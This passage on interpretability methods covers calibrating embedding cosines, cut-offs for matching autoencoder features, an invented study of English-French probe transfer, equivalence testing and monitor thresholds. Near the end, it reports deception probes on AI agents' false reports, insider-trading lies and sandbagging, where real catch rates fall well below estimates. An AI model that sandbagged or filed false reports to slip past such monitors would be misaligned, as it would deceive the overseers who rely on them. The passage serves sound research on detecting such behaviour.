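| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73% | 80% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52% | 85% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29% | 83% |

All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.81 to 0.86. Their cosines differ mainly in scale. Each encoder's vectors occupy a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

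Tacheny's remedy was to fit a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human scale. The simplest version is

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × cosine + b))

where a stretches the encoder's narrow band of scores and b shifts it. Tacheny chose a and b using 5,749 other rated pairs. The curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. Across the six encoders and three kinds of curve, people had rated 79 to 86 per cent of the pairs accepted at 0.8 as that similar, compared with 29 to 73 per cent before calibration.

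The calibrated scores were too low on two other datasets, where people had rated how related the sentences were. For all-mpnet, whose raw cosines were already close to the human ratings, calibration raised the average error on one of these datasets from 0.04 to 0.11. The encoders still agreed with one another, but a calibrated score of 0.8 had its intended meaning only for ratings like those used to fit the curve.

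People can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they can't judge this for two activations. A study of shared concepts therefore needs reference cases that people can judge, such as paraphrases and unrelated texts.

### Cut-offs in use

The most common cut-off for matching features is a cosine of 0.7. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations with different random seeds and paired their features. A dictionary has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it and one that adds it back when rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched the same partner feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, which is a reasonable basis for a cut-off. By this rule, two dictionaries of about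 33,000 features for a small model shared 42 per cent of their features, and two of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

Other researchers then adopted the 0.7 cut-off. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes it from *Unstable Features*. A common cut-off makes studies easier to compare, but it may not suit new data.

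Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis at other cut-offs to see how much the choice mattered. At higher cut-offs, fewer features counted as stable across seeds, but the ranking of dictionary types stayed the same. Their data therefore support comparisons of stability between types better than they support any particular percentage of stable features.

A cosine above 0.7 doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in models that process images. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output:

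error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, a limit Li set before the main experiments. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass. Among pairs whose vectors both had cosines above 0.7, 59, 79 and 89 per cent passed in the three settings tested. No pair below that level passed, so 0.7 worked well for ruling matches out but less well for confirming them. The pass rate also depends on the error limit: in one setting, 7.5 per cent of all pairs passed at 0.1, 12 per cent at 0.25 and 16 per cent at 0.5.

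Researchers use different cut-offs to decide whether two models share a feature. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using the lengths of these vectors:

relative length = ½ × (1 + (chat − base) / max(chat, base))

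A feature counted as shared if this score was between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only if it was at least 0.9. This means that a shared feature's shorter vector is at least 80 per cent as long as its longer one, while a chat-only feature's base vector is at most 20 per cent as long as its chat vector.

Minder and colleagues found that the original training method had largely created the three clear groups of scores that seemed to justify these cut-offs. The method penalised long vectors, which could shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model contained the concept. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), crosscoders can also be biased in the other direction, because training on both models at once favours shared features over exclusive ones. A gap between groups of scores is therefore a good place for a cut-off only if the training method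 didn't create it.

Some cut-offs apply to how far a score exceeds chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) calls a neuron universal if its correlation with neurons in another copy of the model exceeds its correlation with a randomly rotated version of that copy's layer by more than 0.5. The researchers also checked their results at 0.4 and 0.6. They adapted the method from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal across five copies.

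Hanna and colleagues set their own targets for circuits, a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and a size of 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges. They wanted circuits that were faithful but still small enough to interpret. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) instead compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits of the same size. This test can show that a circuit is better than chance, but not that it is nearly complete.

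*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if it loses no more than a stated amount of accuracy, and considers cases in which two faithful circuits for the same task overlap very little. In such cases, low overlap between circuits for two different tasks is weak evidence about whether the tasks share a mechanism. It would be better to compare the overlap across tasks with the overlap between separately found circuits for one task than with a maximum of 1.

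### An invented study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model represents 20 properties of customer emails, such as urgency, sarcasm and threat, the same way in English and French. The numbers in this example are invented. The team writes emails with and without each property, takes three measurements and averages each one across the properties.

To measure feature overlap, the team finds the features that are active only when a property is present. These feature sets have an average IoU of 0.30 for the same property in English and French, compared with 0.18 for different properties and 0.42 for English emails and their English paraphrases.

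The team then trains probes on English emails and tests them on French ones. The probes reach an AUROC of 0.86. A classifier that uses only surface cues, such as punctuation, reaches 0.70, and probes trained on French emails reach 0.94.

Finally, the team inserts the activation for a property from an English email into a French email that lacks the property, then asks the model whether the property is present. The model outputs "yes" in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for a random direction and 80 per cent for an activation from another French email.

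The table gives each score's position between chance (0) and the ceiling (1), calculated like the share of headroom for probes.

| Measure | Score | Chance level or floor | Ceiling | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap (IoU) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Swap success | 55% | 5% | 80% | 0.67 |

### Why a position is not a percentage of a concept

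The table does not show that the languages share half or two thirds of each concept, partly because the position depends on the scale of the measure. Instead of AUROC, the team could report the share of positive cases the probe catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the negative ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, this share can be calculated from the AUROC.

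The earlier formula, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), turns an AUROC of 0.86 into a gap of s = 1.53 standard deviations between the groups' average scores. A threshold that only 1 per cent of negative cases exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. It is therefore 0.80 above the average of the positive cases, and the catch rate is

Φ(1.53 − 2.33) = 0.21

With an AUROC of 0.94, the gap is 2.20 and the catch rate is 0.45.

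| Scale for the same results | Surface cues | English probes | French probes | Position of English probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| Catch rate at 1% false alarms | 6% | 21% | 45% | 0.40 |

The English probes are two thirds, about half, or two fifths of the way to the ceiling, depending on the scale. Feature overlap has the same problem, since its position rises from 0.50 to 0.55 if we convert the IoUs to the fraction of features that two equal-sized sets share.

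An average can also hide large differences between properties. The overlap would average 0.30 if every property scored 0.30, but also if 11 properties averaged 0.38 and the other nine averaged 0.20. In the second case, 11 properties would be close to the ceiling and nine close to chance, so 0.50 would describe none of them.

The probe and swap scores are both at 0.67 by coincidence, since the probe's position describes how well it ranks emails and the swap's describes how often the model changes its answer. The average of the three positions would be 0.61, but it wouldn't measure anything.

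### Choosing a cut-off from known cases

To classify each property as shared or not, the team can choose the cut-off that best separates cases where it already knows the answer. Paraphrases can serve as positive cases and pairs of different properties as negative ones. If the IoUs in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a cut-off of 0.30 misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of the cases in either group. If the 20 properties split as described above, 11 would count as shared.

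The known cases should resemble the cases being judged, as Tacheny's results on the other datasets suggest. A cut-off based on English paraphrases may be too strict for comparisons between languages. The team could also include French paraphrases and test the cut-off on another pair of languages.

### Fixing a margin in advance

A small study can fail to detect even a large difference between a transferred probe and a native one. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't show that a concept is fully shared, although researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models match the originals, rules out this inference in its study plan.

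An equivalence test checks whether a difference is small enough not to matter. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who proposed in 1954 to test whether two averages differ by no more than the smallest difference of practical interest. The researcher fixes this margin before the experiment and later computes a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the test supports equivalence at the usual 5 per cent error level.

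Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to count as equivalent. If a study shows neither a difference nor equivalence, its result is undetermined.

A score reliably above chance is enough to claim that a concept is shared to some extent. Claiming that it is fully shared requires an equivalence test against the ceiling, and claiming that it is not shared at all requires an equivalence test against the chance level.

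In the invented study, the French probes beat the English ones by an average of 0.08 AUROC. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.09 across the 20 properties, which gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.045 to 0.115. Suppose also that the team decided beforehand that a gap below 0.05 wouldn't matter. The gap is reliably above zero, and the team can't claim equivalence because the interval extends above 0.05. Even if the true gap were only 0.02, the team would need about 56 properties for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was below 0.05.

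Studies are often too small to support such claims. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) reconsidered an earlier comparison of two training methods whose AUROCs differed by less than 0.006. With only two training runs per method, the study had about a 3 per cent chance of showing that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, it would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80 per cent chance.

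Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the results because the conclusion can depend on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with 0.03.

The margin also needs a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe using a margin of 0.03, twice its tolerance for comparing layers. When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect. This rule is clear, but it gives the smallest studies the widest margins. For probe transfer, a better basis might be the difference between two native probes trained on separate halves of the data, or the largest loss in performance that would be acceptable in a monitor.

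### Counting the cost of errors

The best threshold for a monitor depends on what each kind of error costs. If false alarms and missed cases are the only costs, a monitor should raise an alarm when

probability of a real case > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose the team uses its English probe to look for threats in 10,000 French emails a day, 100 of which contain a threat. The probe has an AUROC of 0.86, its scores follow the bell curves described above, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit.

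| Cost of a missed threat | Alarm above this probability | Threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 12 | 33 |
| 50 | 2% | 62 | 1,120 |

The same calculation can show whether the English probe is good enough. If a missed threat costs 50 units, a French probe with an AUROC of 0.94 would reduce the total cost of errors by about 1,100 units a day. Whether to train one then depends on how much it costs to label French emails.

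Real scores may not follow bell curves. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using software tools. A probe for false reports had an AUROC of 0.979, which under bell curves would imply a catch rate of about 71 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms. The actual rate was 19 per cent, or seven of 37 cases. It rose to 57 per cent at 2 per cent false alarms and to 100 per cent at 5 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the study calculated AUROC for whole records and false alarms for single turns, but it suggests that the bell-curve estimate can be far too high.

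Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that thresholds can't be carried over between types of probe either.

### Wording the claim

The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. The table gives three versions for the invented study.

| Strength | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Features for the same property overlap more between English and French (IoU 0.30) than features for different properties do (0.18)." | A score above chance when the team shuffles whole properties |
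| Moderate | "For these 20 properties, English directions partly carry over to French. English probes score 0.86 on French emails, between surface cues (0.70) and French probes (0.94). Inserting English activations changes 55% of answers, compared with 5% for random directions and 80% for French activations." | Probe and swap scores above their controls, with the ceilings stated |
| Strong | "The model uses the same directions for these properties in English and French." | Probe and swap scores within a preset margin of their ceilings, and similar damage in both languages when the team deletes the directions |

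The invented results support the moderate claim but not the strong one, because the probes failed their equivalence test and the team has not deleted anything.

Researchers should reserve the word "uses" for results from interventions, and they should name the contexts they tested. "Shared between English and French" is accurate here, but calling the concept "language-independent" would require testing many more languages.

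### What to report

Confidence intervals often reflect only the number of prompts, although the choice of concepts and contexts can matter more. Suppose the team resamples its emails and gets an interval of 0.48 to 0.52 for the position of the feature overlap. If the 20 properties split into the two groups described above, resampling whole properties would give about 0.34 to 0.66. The wider interval is the right one for a general claim about properties of this kind.

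Resampling can't show how the result would change in other contexts. Knopov and Shvai make the same point about benchmarks: only testing on several shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Yoo and Skapars took probes trained on role-playing lies and tested them in three new contexts. They also trained native probes in those contexts, using the 100 largest components of the activations. The last column uses an AUROC of 0.5 as the floor.

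| New context | Transferred probe | Native probe | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.936 | 0.86 |
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.950 | 0.46 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.29 |

The average position is 0.53, but a study that tested only one of these contexts could have reported either nearly complete or quite poor transfer, depending on the context.

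A report of a shared concept should contain the following items, shown here with entries from the invented study:

1. **Claim:** English directions for 20 properties of emails partly carry over to French.
2. **Measure:** AUROC of English probes on French emails, including how the team trained the probes and prepared the activations.
3. **Chance level:** 0.70, from a classifier that uses only surface cues.
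4. **Ceiling:** 0.94, from probes trained on French emails.
5. **Uncertainty:** intervals from resampling emails and from resampling whole properties. With only one pair of languages, the study can't estimate the variation between languages.
6. **Layers searched:** one middle layer, chosen in advance, so the chance level needs no correction for a search.
7. **A second measure that could have disagreed:** swap success of 55 per cent. A second type of probe would have been a weaker check, because it could have read the same directions even if the model never used them.
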